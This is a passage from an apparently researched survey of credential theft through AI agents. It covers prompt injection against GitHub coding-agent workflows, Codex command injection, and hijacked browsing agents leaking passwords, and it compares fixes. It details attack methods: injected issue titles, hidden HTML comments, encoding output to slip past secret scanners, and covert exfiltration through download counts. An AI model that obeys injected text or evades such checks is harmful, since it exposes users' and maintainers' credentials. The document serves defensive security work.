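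The remaining 54 skills contained hardcoded credentials but did not leak any while running. They are not included in the 89.6%, but they may be the easiest to exploit, because anyone can copy the credentials from the public source code without using an agent. The sandbox used mock credentials that could not log in to anything, and the paper does not report testing whether the real ones found in the code still work.

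### Secrets that survive in copies

After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, so if an author deletes a key from the original, it stays in the fork until the fork's owner removes it too. Copies installed on users' computers presumably keep the key as well.

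Malicious code survives in the same way. Chen and colleagues found one payload in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. After a report about the trading skill, maintainers banned its publisher and found four more copies by searching for the skill's name, but the code continued to spread. A search by name misses renamed copies. Copying is common on ClawHub too, where Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills, about a fifth of which included skills by different authors.

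Revoking a hardcoded key makes every copy of it harmless. Chen and colleagues write that the credentials in the forks "remain active", but they don't describe testing this, and some skill authors may have revoked their keys when they deleted them from their skills. Malicious skills have no comparable remedy, because each user has to find and delete their own copy and then replace any token it could have read.

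### How common the leaks are

If the sample is representative, about 5,200 skills on SkillsMP leak credentials. In the sample, 352 skills (2.1%) had information exposure. Li and colleagues found a much lower rate on ClawHub in March 2026, when they checked all 48,682 skills there for printed credentials. They confirmed 22 leaks and estimated about 125 more, or 0.3% of the marketplace in total.

Several differences could explain this gap. Chen and colleagues ran the skills, which reveals secrets that exist only while a program is running, and they also counted leaks under attack. Li and colleagues analysed code in Python and JavaScript and accepted a case only if the script printed a real secret. That standard excluded 411 of the 433 skills that seemed to print a credential, because they printed something else, such as a server name or a masked key. The two marketplaces may also differ. Nobody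 has applied both methods to the same skills, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Chen and colleagues will have missed some leaks because they dropped 8,343 skills after the keyword search, their code analysis could not follow a secret from one variable to another, and they stopped each run after two minutes. But if the agent, rather than the skill, caused some of the 237 attack-induced leaks, then 3.1% overstates the share of skills that are faulty.

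More important for judging the harm, the study weights every skill equally, no matter how many people use it. One popular skill that prints tokens could expose more people than hundreds of abandoned ones. The study also can't show whether anyone stole a token, because the sandbox contained only mock credentials and the researchers had no access to the services' login records, where misuse of real credentials would appear. Even for the 83 malicious skills, they established what the code does but did not count victims.

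### AgentLeak and messages between agents

Users rarely check an agent's printed output or the messages that agents send each other. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) studied these messages in *AgentLeak*. They wrote 1,000 scenarios about healthcare, finance, law and business, in which one agent coordinates the work of another. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive details, but the task required only three. They counted a leak if any of the others appeared in a message, in shared memory or in the final answer.

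Across 4,979 runs, leaks appeared in the final answer in 27.2% and in the messages between agents in 68.8%. In 41.7% of the runs, the agents overshared internally but the final answer was clean, so checking only the answer would have missed the problem. In a smaller test, a filter on the final answer reduced leaks there from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. A prototype that filtered the internal messages and memory reduced leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. This result and the skills study both support filtering text before it enters a model's context, because a filter on the final answer acts too late.

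The leak rates that El Yagoubi and colleagues reported are not comparable with the 3.1% of skills, because the researchers counted runs, used personal and business records, and treated unnecessary sharing between trusted agents as a leak. They classified 82% of the leaks they detected as paraphrases, which can reveal a diagnosis but not a usable token. The models they tested were also old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

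*CredLeakBench* (2026) measures whether agents give credentials to phishing sites and other illegitimate destinations. Leakage was a consistent problem across the seven models tested, even when the agent was only monitoring an inbox and the user had not asked it to log in anywhere. Restrictive policies reduced leaks partly by making the agents less willing to act. Having the agent verify the destination first could reduce leaks and help it complete legitimate tasks. But agents that avoided a phishing site rarely went on to complete the task through a trusted one.

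## Tokens taken from coding agents on GitHub and in OpenAI's Codex

Many projects run coding agents on GitHub's servers. A leaky skill exposes a token only after a user starts an agent, but these agents start automatically when somebody reports a bug or proposes a change. A stranger can therefore start one and write the text it reads. In 2026, several research teams used this to take tokens from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and attackers used it against a coding tool called Cline.

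### How an agent runs in a GitHub workflow

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for automating tasks such as running tests. A project's maintainers write a workflow, a file that specifies a series of steps and the event that triggers them. When that event happens, GitHub starts a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, to carry out the steps. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may receive a GitHub token for the repository, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and API keys for other services, in addition to the project's files. Many of these credentials are in the process environment.

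This was less risky when every step was fixed in advance, because a test script does the same thing whatever a bug report says. An agent's next step depends on what it reads. Suppose a project uses one to sort incoming issues:

1. A stranger opens an issue, and GitHub starts a runner.
2. The workflow starts the agent with a GitHub token and the API key for its model in the environment.
3. The software around the model puts the issue's title and text into the context.
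4. The model requests commands, and the software runs them on the same machine as the secrets.
5. The agent posts a comment or changes the issue, and the stranger can read the result.

Even a workflow with no other secrets needs the API key to pay for the model, so an attacker nearly always has something to steal. The last step gives the attacker a way to collect it.

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks. But maintainers can choose a different trigger that supplies the secrets, and the default doesn't cover workflows triggered by issues, since issues don't come from forks.

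Microsoft began its research after finding hidden instructions in public repositories that used AI workflows. One attacker had targeted a copy of a large documentation project, apparently to test the method. The project's bot could search files, read them and open pull requests. The attacker posted an issue that looked like a feature request but told the bot, step by step, to add an invisible element to a page and propose the change. If a maintainer had accepted it, the page would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. The attacker did not need the bot's own token, because the bot could propose the change itself.

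### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack that worked on three widely used agents. He found it in Anthropic's agent, then tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. His account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), calls the attack "Comment and Control" after "command and control", the usual term for the channel attackers use to direct hijacked machines. GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen tokens, so the attacker did not need a server.

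The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic workflow that checks pull requests for security flaws. The workflow copied the pull request's title directly into the prompt, set no limits on Claude's tools, and passed its whole process environment to Claude Code. Guan wrote a title that appeared to end the review task and then told Claude to list the running processes and their environments. The list contained the Anthropic API key and a GitHub token. Claude returned it as a "security finding", which the workflow posted as a comment on the pull request. An attacker could instead take the credentials from the workflow's log, which maintainers rarely read.

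Gemini CLI Action, Google's equivalent for issues, put an issue's title, text and comments into the prompt. According to ThreatCluster's copy of a press report, the researchers overrode Gemini's safety instructions by adding a fake "trusted content" section after the real content. Gemini then posted its own API key in a public comment.

GitHub Copilot Agent was harder to attack. It takes on an issue only when someone assigns the issue to it, and it delivers its work as a pull request. Guan put his instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub hides on the displayed page but which the model receives. A maintainer would see a harmless request for debugging and assign it. GitHub had also added three defences outside the model, and each had a gap:

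- A filter removed sensitive values from the environment of the agent's shell. Copilot's main process and its MCP server kept theirs, and a command in the shell could read them.
- A scanner checked the agent's changes for known key formats before the upload. The agent had encoded the output, so nothing matched.
- A firewall let the agent contact only approved sites. GitHub was one of them, because the agent has to upload its work there.

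Guan decoded a 158 KB file in the pull request and found four credentials, including a GitHub token and a token for Copilot's own service. The firewall worked as designed, but egress control can't stop a theft when the attacker can read an approved destination. If the filter had covered every process, the agent would have had no credentials to upload.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid small rewards. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. It said the workflow "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and blocked the command that lists processes, but Guan pointed out that other commands reveal the same values. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he said the attack on Claude still worked in principle, though he had not tried a full bypass of the fix. Google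 paid $1,337 and added warnings to Gemini's standing instructions, but left its tools unchanged.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with the environment filter's code, which he had extracted from Copilot's software, as proof that GitHub had meant to prevent this. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but still called the problem a known design limitation.

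None of the three published an advisory or vulnerability identifier for these flaws, according to daily.dev. Many projects pin their workflows to a particular version of an agent, and their maintainers may rely on such notices to know when to upgrade.

### Keeping strangers from starting the agent

By default, Anthropic's general-purpose workflow, Claude Code GitHub Actions, ran only for users with write access to the repository, which should have made it much harder to attack. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK of the security company GMO Flatt Security explains how he got around this restriction.

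The check accepted every GitHub App, a kind of program with its own account on GitHub. Anyone can create an app, install it on a repository of their own, and have it open an issue in any public repository, even if the maintainers haven't installed it. Only one of the workflow's two modes also checked that a human had started it.

RyotaK demonstrated the consequences with the workflow that sorted issues for Claude Code's own repository. He wrote an issue that looked like an error message followed by commands. Claude treated this as a failure to read the issue and ran the commands to recover. Claude Code runs some read-only commands without approval, and Claude used one of them to print the process environment. It then wrote the contents back into the issue with an editing tool that the workflow allowed.

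The most valuable item in the environment was a credential for requesting other credentials. The workflow normally uses it as follows:

1. It presents the credential to GitHub and receives a signed statement of which workflow is running and in which repository.
2. It sends the statement to Anthropic's server.
3. The server checks the signature and returns a token for the Claude GitHub App, which can change code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

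With this exchange, the maintainers don't have to store a permanent token in the repository. However, the first credential is also a bearer token, and it was in the environment of an agent that strangers could steer. An attacker who copied it could exchange it for the powerful token themselves. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the repository that holds the workflow's own source code, so an attacker could have changed the software that every other project downloads.

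RyotaK's second finding concerned Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied. The workflow let any user start the agent, but the agent's GitHub token could edit only issues, not code. An attacker could trick Claude into including this token in the run's public summary, then wait for a trusted user to ask Claude for help in an issue. The attacker could use the token to edit that issue before Claude read it, injecting instructions into a second workflow that trusted the issue's text and had access to the powerful token.

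Anthropic fixed the first flaw within four days of RyotaK's report in January, and the rest in several rounds between February and April. It turned off the public summary, made the workflow ignore text edited after the workflow started, and removed secrets from the environment of the commands that Claude runs. It also restricted a GitHub command for viewing issues, because the command accepted web addresses and could send a secret to an attacker's server as part of an address. By then, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system. He still advises against letting strangers start the agent.

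On 17 February, before the last of these fixes, someone exploited a similar misconfiguration in the repository of Cline, another coding agent. They obtained a token for publishing Cline on npm and released a malicious version containing an unauthorised agent, according to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*. Cline's maintainers could have prevented the release by keeping the publishing token out of reach of any workflow that a stranger could start. The malicious version was available for about eight hours, and anyone who installed or updated Cline in that time could have received it.

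### The numbered flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI

Removing secrets from the environment of Claude's commands left a gap, which Microsoft reported in April. Claude Code ran commands in a sandbox, but its main process read files, and that process still had the API key in its environment. Linux presents a process's environment as a file. When an injected instruction told Claude to read that file, the key entered the context. Microsoft's instruction described the task as a compliance review and had Claude alter the key before printing it, to get past both the model's caution and GitHub's secret scanner. Anthropic blocked access to such files six days after the report.

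An attacker also needs a way to get the key out. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes an unusual one, citing Anthropic's advisory. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and anyone can create pages, so Claude Code could open any address there without asking the user, even if the workflow had restricted its tools. Claude could leak a secret without posting anything, because Hugging Face counts the downloads of each file. An attacker could upload a set of files, have Claude request some of them in a pattern that encoded the secret, and then work out the secret from the download counts.

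At the Black Hat conference in August, the security company Novee presented a full attack on Anthropic's own repository, in which a single issue led to the theft of GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, gives CVE-2026-54316 as the number Anthropic eventually assigned. The official entry is much narrower than the attack. It covers only the Hugging Face channel and starts from the point where the attacker has already injected instructions, so a maintainer who read only the entry could underestimate the danger.

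Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two flaws. In one, Gemini CLI ignored a maintainer's list of permitted commands when it ran in "yolo" mode, which approves actions without asking. Permitting one harmless command therefore in effect permitted all commands. SC Media reports that Novee used a flaw in Gemini CLI to read credentials from the parent process's environment. Guan had done much the same with Copilot.

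The other flaw, which did not involve the model, was that Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it when no user was present. A stranger's pull request could include a settings file with malicious values. According to the official description, quoted in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the error was in the program that launches the sandbox. The attacker's command therefore ran on the host machine before the sandbox started.

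The advisory credits researchers from Novee and Pillar Security and does not mention Guan or his attack, so it does not appear to be a late notice of Comment and Control.

| Flaw | Reported by | Fix | Severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub App could start the Claude workflow | RyotaK | 16 January 2026; all his findings by version 1.0.94 of the workflow | 7.8 |
| Claude Code could read its own environment as a file | Microsoft | 5 May 2026, Claude Code 2.1.128 | Not given |
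| Data could leave through Hugging Face (CVE-2026-54316) | Novee, according to Underhill | Claude Code 2.1.163 | 6.0 |
| Gemini CLI trusted project folders and ignored its command list (CVE-2026-12537) | Novee and Pillar Security | Gemini CLI 0.39.1, advisory of 24 April 2026 | 10.0 |

The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw is worst. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the Gemini flaw at 10.0 under the current version of the scoring system and 7.8 under the previous version, but Google's advisory lists it at 10.0 under the previous version too. The Hugging Face flaw's score of 6.0 covers only one step in an attack that ended with stolen credentials.

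Novee also attacked a workflow in which OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to find duplicate issues. Codex ran twice in the same folder. An injected instruction made the first run write an AGENTS.md file, which the second run loaded as its own instructions. OpenAI separated the two runs in its repository and documented the file as untrusted. It did not change Codex itself, according to ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026), so other projects with the same setup have to fix their own workflows. Novee found similar configurations of the three companies' agents in more than 100 public repositories. BeyondMachines reports that an investigation called PromptPwnd confirmed the same general weakness at five or more Fortune 500 companies.

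### The Codex branch name

Codex can also work on a repository in OpenAI's cloud. The user chooses a branch, a separate, named line of changes in the repository, and describes a task. OpenAI's software then starts a container, a kind of sandbox, and copies the repository into it using the user's short-lived GitHub token, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026).

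In December 2025 Phantom Labs, the research team of the security company BeyondTrust, reported a flaw in this process to OpenAI. The software inserted the branch name into the text of a git command, then passed that text to a shell. A shell treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another, so if the branch name contained them, the shell ran the rest of the name as a new command. It did so inside a container that already held the user's token in plain text.

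The attacker needed a repository in which they could create a branch. *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (2026) describes this as write access to the victim's repository, while SecurityV0 (2026) describes a victim who uses Codex on a repository that the attacker controls. In both accounts, the attacker created a branch whose name contained a command and waited for someone to start a Codex task on it. The command then read the token and sent it out. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026), the researchers used Unicode characters, such as a wide space from East Asian scripts, to make the name look normal on screen.

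The attacker could use the token to reach private code and workflows that the victim had connected to Codex. The flaw affected the ChatGPT website and Codex's command-line tool, developer kit and editor extension.

This was ordinary command injection. The shell ran the attacker's command while the software was preparing the task, so the attack would have worked even if the model had been immune to prompt injection. The same mistake occurs in workflows that contain no AI. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a workflow of the Angular web framework that inserted a branch name into a shell command. That workflow had a read-only token and no secrets, so there was almost nothing to steal directly, but the cache, where workflows keep files for later runs, could offer a way to reach more privileged workflows.

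Unlike prompt injection, command injection has an exact fix. The software can pass the branch name to git as a separate value, which the shell never interprets, or reject names that contain unexpected characters. OpenAI released a first fix on 23 December 2025 and one specifically for branch names on 22 January 2026. On 30 January it added further protection against shell commands and limited what the GitHub token could access. BeyondTrust published its findings on 30 March.

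Programmers still have to apply the remedy everywhere outside text is passed to a command. In September 2026, the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed another flaw in how Codex handled text it passed to git. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on the computer of a user who opened a malicious folder.

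### What the short lifetime was worth

The Codex token is a useful test of short lifetimes because OpenAI had already adopted them. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*, Phantom Labs noticed early on that the token expired quickly. The researchers therefore automated the attack to steal the token and use it before it expired. They also automated it against several users of the same repository.

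Short token lifetimes are least effective against this kind of attack. The token must stay valid while Codex works, and the malicious command runs at the start of that period. A program can copy a private repository in seconds, and the copy remains after the token expires. The malicious branch also remains until somebody deletes it, so each new task a user starts on it can give the attacker another token.

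The expiry would have helped against slower leaks. A Codex token that an attacker found in a log a week later would have been useless, but the Anthropic and Gemini API keys in Comment and Control would probably still have worked.

The tokens' short lifetime forced the attacker to prepare a program in advance and repeat the attack for each new token, but it did not protect the code that the tokens gave access to. That protection depended on the tokens' scope, which OpenAI did not reduce until January.

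### Comparing the fixes

The companies tried four kinds of fix. Cleaning the input solved the Codex problem because a shell follows exact rules about which characters start a command. It doesn't solve the problem for agents that read GitHub issues, because a model has no such rules and the agent needs the issue text to do its job. Some cleaning is still worthwhile, such as removing hidden HTML comments so that the model receives the same text the maintainer sees. Google's warnings in Gemini's instructions are weaker because they depend on the model following them.

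Removing tools is more reliable, but blocking one dangerous command leaves all the others available. Guan recommends allowing only the few tools that the job requires. Someone still has to check what each allowed tool can do with unusual input. RyotaK's command for viewing issues could contact an attacker's server, and the file reader in Microsoft's test could open the process environment. The list of allowed tools also has to be enforced, and Gemini CLI did not enforce it in "yolo" mode.

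Removing secrets from the environment addresses the problem more directly, but Anthropic and GitHub both removed them only from the shell's environment and left them in another process on the same machine. That process calls the model, so it needs the API key. Preventing this exposure requires moving the key off the machine where the agent works, for example into a vault with a proxy.

The fourth fix is to have a separate step make changes to the repository. Microsoft recommends the design of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, in which the agent has read-only access and produces a request in a fixed form, such as "add the label 'bug' to issue 12". A second step, with its own permissions, checks the request against what the maintainers have allowed and carries it out. The token that can change the repository is never in the agent's environment.

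In RyotaK's first attack, this would have stopped the agent from writing the environment back into the issue, provided that the second step accepted only labels. If the second step also accepted free text, as it must to post code review comments, a hijacked agent could put a stolen key in a comment and the second step would post it. The steps must also be properly separate, which the two stages of OpenAI's duplicate finder were not, because the first could write to the folder from which the second took its instructions.

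Microsoft also recommends a rule for deciding how much of this a workflow needs. An agent should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. An ordinary issue-sorting agent breaks this rule because it reads strangers' text, holds an API key and posts replies. Moving the key behind a proxy and the write actions into a separate step leaves the agent with only untrusted input. A stranger could still trick it into choosing the wrong label, but a maintainer can correct that.

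## Browsing agents hijacked while signed in

In the GitHub attacks, the attacker usually needed the agent to find a token and post it somewhere. An attacker who hijacks a browsing agent can often skip both steps, because the browser is already signed in to the user's email, bank or password manager and the agent can act in those accounts. Security researchers have used a calendar invite to take over a password manager account this way, and a puzzle page to copy login details from a GitHub repository.

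### A cookie the agent never reads

When an agent clicks "send" in a user's webmail, the browser adds the session cookie to the request. The cookie never enters the agent's context, so a filter that removes secrets from the context has nothing to remove.

Some agents also fetch pages through a tool call, without clicking anything. The browser attaches the user's cookies to these requests too, according to *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) by the security company Trail of Bits. In one test, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained hidden instructions. The agent loaded a second site where the user was signed in, copied a personal detail, and opened a web address that included it. Trail of Bits does not name the browsers, because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure.

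Trail of Bits compares hijacking a signed-in browsing agent to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site. Websites commonly defend against forgery by putting an unpredictable value in their own forms and rejecting any request without it. A hostile page can't read that value, but a hijacked agent opens the real form and submits it with the value included, so the defence does not help.

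An attacker can also use an agent to sign the user in to the attacker's account. Trail of Bits did this silently by having an agent open a login link for another service. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own.

### Why separating websites does little

Browsers have kept websites apart since 1995 with the same-origin policy. An origin is a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. A script on a page from one origin can't read a page from another, so a hostile page in one tab can't read the balance on a bank's page open in another tab.

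The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but an agent works more like a user, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into another. The agent keeps what it reads at the bank in its context when it moves to another site, and the browser enforces no boundary within that context. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) concludes that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. PPC Land quotes Shivan Kaul Sahib, who heads privacy and security at the browser maker Brave, calling such protections "effectively useless" once an assistant follows a malicious page's instructions.

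Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven browsers in January and February 2026 with websites they had built themselves.

| Agent | Reads an embedded page from another site | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Followed the test page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | After permission | After permission |
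| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Every agent received pages as the signed-in user would see them, although Atlas's agent mode did so only after the user switched it to a logged-in state. Atlas in agent mode and Claude in Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

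In Atlas, the researchers used the agent to move data in both directions between a page and another site's page embedded in it. Stealing data from the main page is more realistic. For example, an advertisement on a mail site could take the contents of an email. Stealing from the embedded page is harder because many sensitive sites block other sites from embedding them.

The last column of the table comes from a crude test in which the user told the agent to do what the page instructed. Claude, Gemini and Comet refused. However, they have the abilities the attack requires, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a more sophisticated injection might work. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined it and Anthropic did not respond. Firefox AI Mode was both the least risky and the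 least capable browser.

### A calendar invite and a 1Password account

In September 2025, Perplexity announced that its browser, Comet, would work with the password manager 1Password. This prompted Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, to test whether a hijacked Comet could get at the user's passwords. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes two successful attacks.

Signing in to 1Password on a new device requires both the account password and a Secret Key, which 1Password generates on the user's own device and cannot recover, so a stolen account password is not enough. On a computer already in use, however, the 1Password browser extension automatically signs the user in to 1Password's website whenever the extension is unlocked. In Zenity's tests, it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default, and during that time the agent could in effect access the vault.

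The attacker sends the victim a calendar invite. It begins with ordinary meeting details, and the instructions for the agent are far below them, where few people would scroll. The instructions imitate the format in which Comet represents buttons and internal reminders, which makes the model more likely to follow them. The attack begins when the user asks Comet to accept the meeting:

1. Comet reads the whole description and opens 1Password's website in the background.
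2. The unlocked extension signs in to the website.
3. The agent searches for a saved login, opens it and reveals the password, which enters its context.
4. The agent opens a web address on the attacker's server that contains the username and password, and the server records them.
5. The agent returns to the calendar and reports that it has completed the task.

The hijacked agent misuses the signed-in 1Password session to disclose a credential that the attacker can use from any machine. The attacker never obtains the session cookie itself. Opening the attacker's address looks like any other page load, so it did not trigger a confirmation request.

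For the second attack, Zenity changed the instructions in the invite. The agent opened the account settings and started a password change. The extension filled in the current password, and the agent entered a new one chosen by the attacker. 1Password then offered a recovery document containing the Secret Key. The agent sent the key and the user's email address to the attacker, who now had everything needed to sign in from another device. A 1Password account may hold API keys and recovery codes as well as passwords, so this takeover could lead to takeovers of many other accounts.

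If the user had set up a second factor, the attacker could not have signed in, even with the new password. Single sign-on, where a company's login system controls access, would have stopped the agent from changing the password. Neither would have prevented the first attack, because the user was already signed in. The eight-hour limit did not help either, since the agent needed only a few minutes while the extension was unlocked.

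### The fixes and the question of fault

Zenity reported the attacks to both companies on 3 November 2025. On 24 November, 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but added a setting to turn off automatic sign-in and published an advisory on 30 January 2026. Perplexity introduced its own measures on 13 February, and Zenity (2026) made the attacks public on 3 March.

In 1Password's *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) describe an "ecosystem-level risk". They say the attack did not break 1Password's encryption or bypass its controls, and the agent did only what a signed-in user could do. Zenity agrees that the flaw is not specific to 1Password, and reports that 1Password says the root cause is the way Comet carries out tasks.

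That account fairly describes how the attack began, but 1Password's default settings determined how far it could go. When 1Password announced the integration with Comet, it said that filling in credentials would depend on "explicitly user driven action", but signing in to 1Password's website required no such action.

Hall and Sen also point out that the extension fills a login only on the matching site, gives access to one item at a time and cannot export a whole vault. These limits did little to prevent the takeover, because the extension filled in the 1Password password on 1Password's own site, as it was supposed to, and the attacker could then sign in and read everything.

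Zenity says that turning off 1Password's automatic sign-in and making it ask the user before filling in a password would together have prevented the attack. Perplexity's strongest measure, a list of sites where the agent may not operate, would also have prevented it if the list had included 1Password. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* notes that users have to set up all of these protections themselves. Perplexity also improved its detection of injected instructions and made Comet ask for confirmation more often. Zenity has less confidence in these changes because attackers can reword their instructions and users who see many prompts start approving them by habit.

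Blocks enforced in code can have gaps too. In Zenity Labs' companion *PerplexedBrowser* post, a similar invite made Comet open files on the user's computer and send a file of credentials to the attacker. Perplexity blocked local file addresses on 23 January 2026, but four days later Zenity reported getting around the block by writing the address in another form. Perplexity's second patch worked when Zenity tested it in February, but Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes a further bypass that used yet another form. Blocking known forms of an address has the same weakness as the list of forbidden file names that Hardy rejected for the compiler at Tymshare, because someone has to think of every case.

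### BioShocking

In June 2026, the security company LayerX described an attack that worked on five AI browsers and one browser extension. It named the attack BioShocking after the video game BioShock, whose main character has been brainwashed into obeying a certain phrase.

The user opens the attacker's page and asks the agent to solve a puzzle on it. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. The page then tells the agent to go to another address and copy the text there. This address looks like part of the game but redirects to a GitHub repository that the user can open while signed in. LayerX had planted an SSH username and password there in a plain-text file. All six agents copied them and gave them to the attacker's page as part of the game.

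The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on the puzzle page from reading the repository, but the agent copied the text from one site to the other. LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before copying anything from a signed-in account, and refusing would have stopped this attack. Keeping the SSH login out of the repository would also have prevented the agent from copying it there, but a real attacker could direct the agent to the user's email instead.

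| Product | Company | Reported | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Claude in Chrome (extension) | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

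LayerX does not explain what OpenAI changed or how Anthropic's patch failed. Underhill's *BioShocking AI* (2026), The Hacker News's article and SecurityWeek's *'BioShocking' Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* repeat LayerX's account without adding tests of their own.

LayerX says the agents stopped applying their safety rules once the game had convinced them that they were no longer in the real world. This explanation is plausible, but LayerX doesn't report a comparison with a page that asks for the same text without the false sums. Some of the agents might have copied the text even without the sums, because the user had asked them to play and the address did not reveal where it led.

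The OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, wrongly credits the University of Washington, as well as LayerX, with the technique in a summary that the monitor labels as AI-generated. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not use the puzzle, and they had presented their separate study of the same-origin policy in April. The entry also classifies BioShocking as an incident with realised harm, even though LayerX ran it in a controlled test with a planted secret.

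### How one session leads to lasting access

An attacker may still have access to the user's data after the user closes the browser or signs out. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes an attack by Zenity that starts when a user asks Claude in Chrome to summarise recent emails. Hidden instructions in one email cause Claude to run the attacker's code in the user's signed-in pages. The code copies the inbox and shares every file in the user's Google Drive with an account that the attacker controls. The files stay shared until somebody notices and removes the permission.

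Zenity also used the mailbox to take over Slack and X accounts. The attacker requested a sign-in or password reset, and the agent read the verification code in Gmail and sent it to the attacker, who used it to open a new session on their own machine. Emailed codes are therefore a poor second factor when an agent can read the user's email.

Zenity demonstrated misuse in Atlas that revoking a token could not undo. A comment on X led the agent to the user's WhatsApp account, where it sent phishing messages to every contact. In another test, the agent filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's restrictions stopped the agent from pressing the final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

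Zenity had reported the attacks on both products by January 2026, but both were still unpatched when SecurityWeek covered the attacks in August. Anthropic had classified the reports as "informative". OpenAI acknowledged its report, but there was no easy patch because the attack uses the agent's intended abilities to read web pages and act on signed-in sites. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* makes the same point about the agent acting as the user on every site.

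*Pwning OpenAI Atlas* describes a conventional bug in the same browser that let Pedhapati and sudi control tabs and capture OAuth tokens for any site. The bug exposed the tokens themselves, but it is easier to repair because fixing the code would stop it without making the agent less useful.

### A same-origin policy for agents

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's context. The software would keep a list of every origin the agent has read from. While the list is empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. After reading from one origin, it could contact only that origin. After reading from two, it could not send any requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

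This rule would have stopped Comet from going from the calendar to 1Password. It would also stop an agent from copying a flight time from an email to a calendar on another site, which is the kind of task people want an agent for.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a less restrictive design called SOPGuard, which labels each piece of data with the site it came from. The label stays with the data when the agent summarises or rewrites it, and SOPGuard asks the user for approval before the agent writes the data to a different site. In the paper's tests, SOPGuard reduced unauthorised transfers to zero and added 2% to 6% to the running time. It still depends on users reading each request before they approve it.

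Some attacks take place entirely within one site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names and parts of other messages. An agent able to use the chat could then send these to the attacker through Instagram. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a direct message that tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. A rule based only on origins would allow both attacks. To catch them, the software must also distinguish private from public parts of a site and record whether a stranger's text has influenced the agent.

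### How often the attacks work

Neither Zenity nor LayerX gives a success rate, so their demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how reliable they are. Zenity says an attacker can refine an invite on their own test accounts until it works with many different user requests, then send it to the target once.

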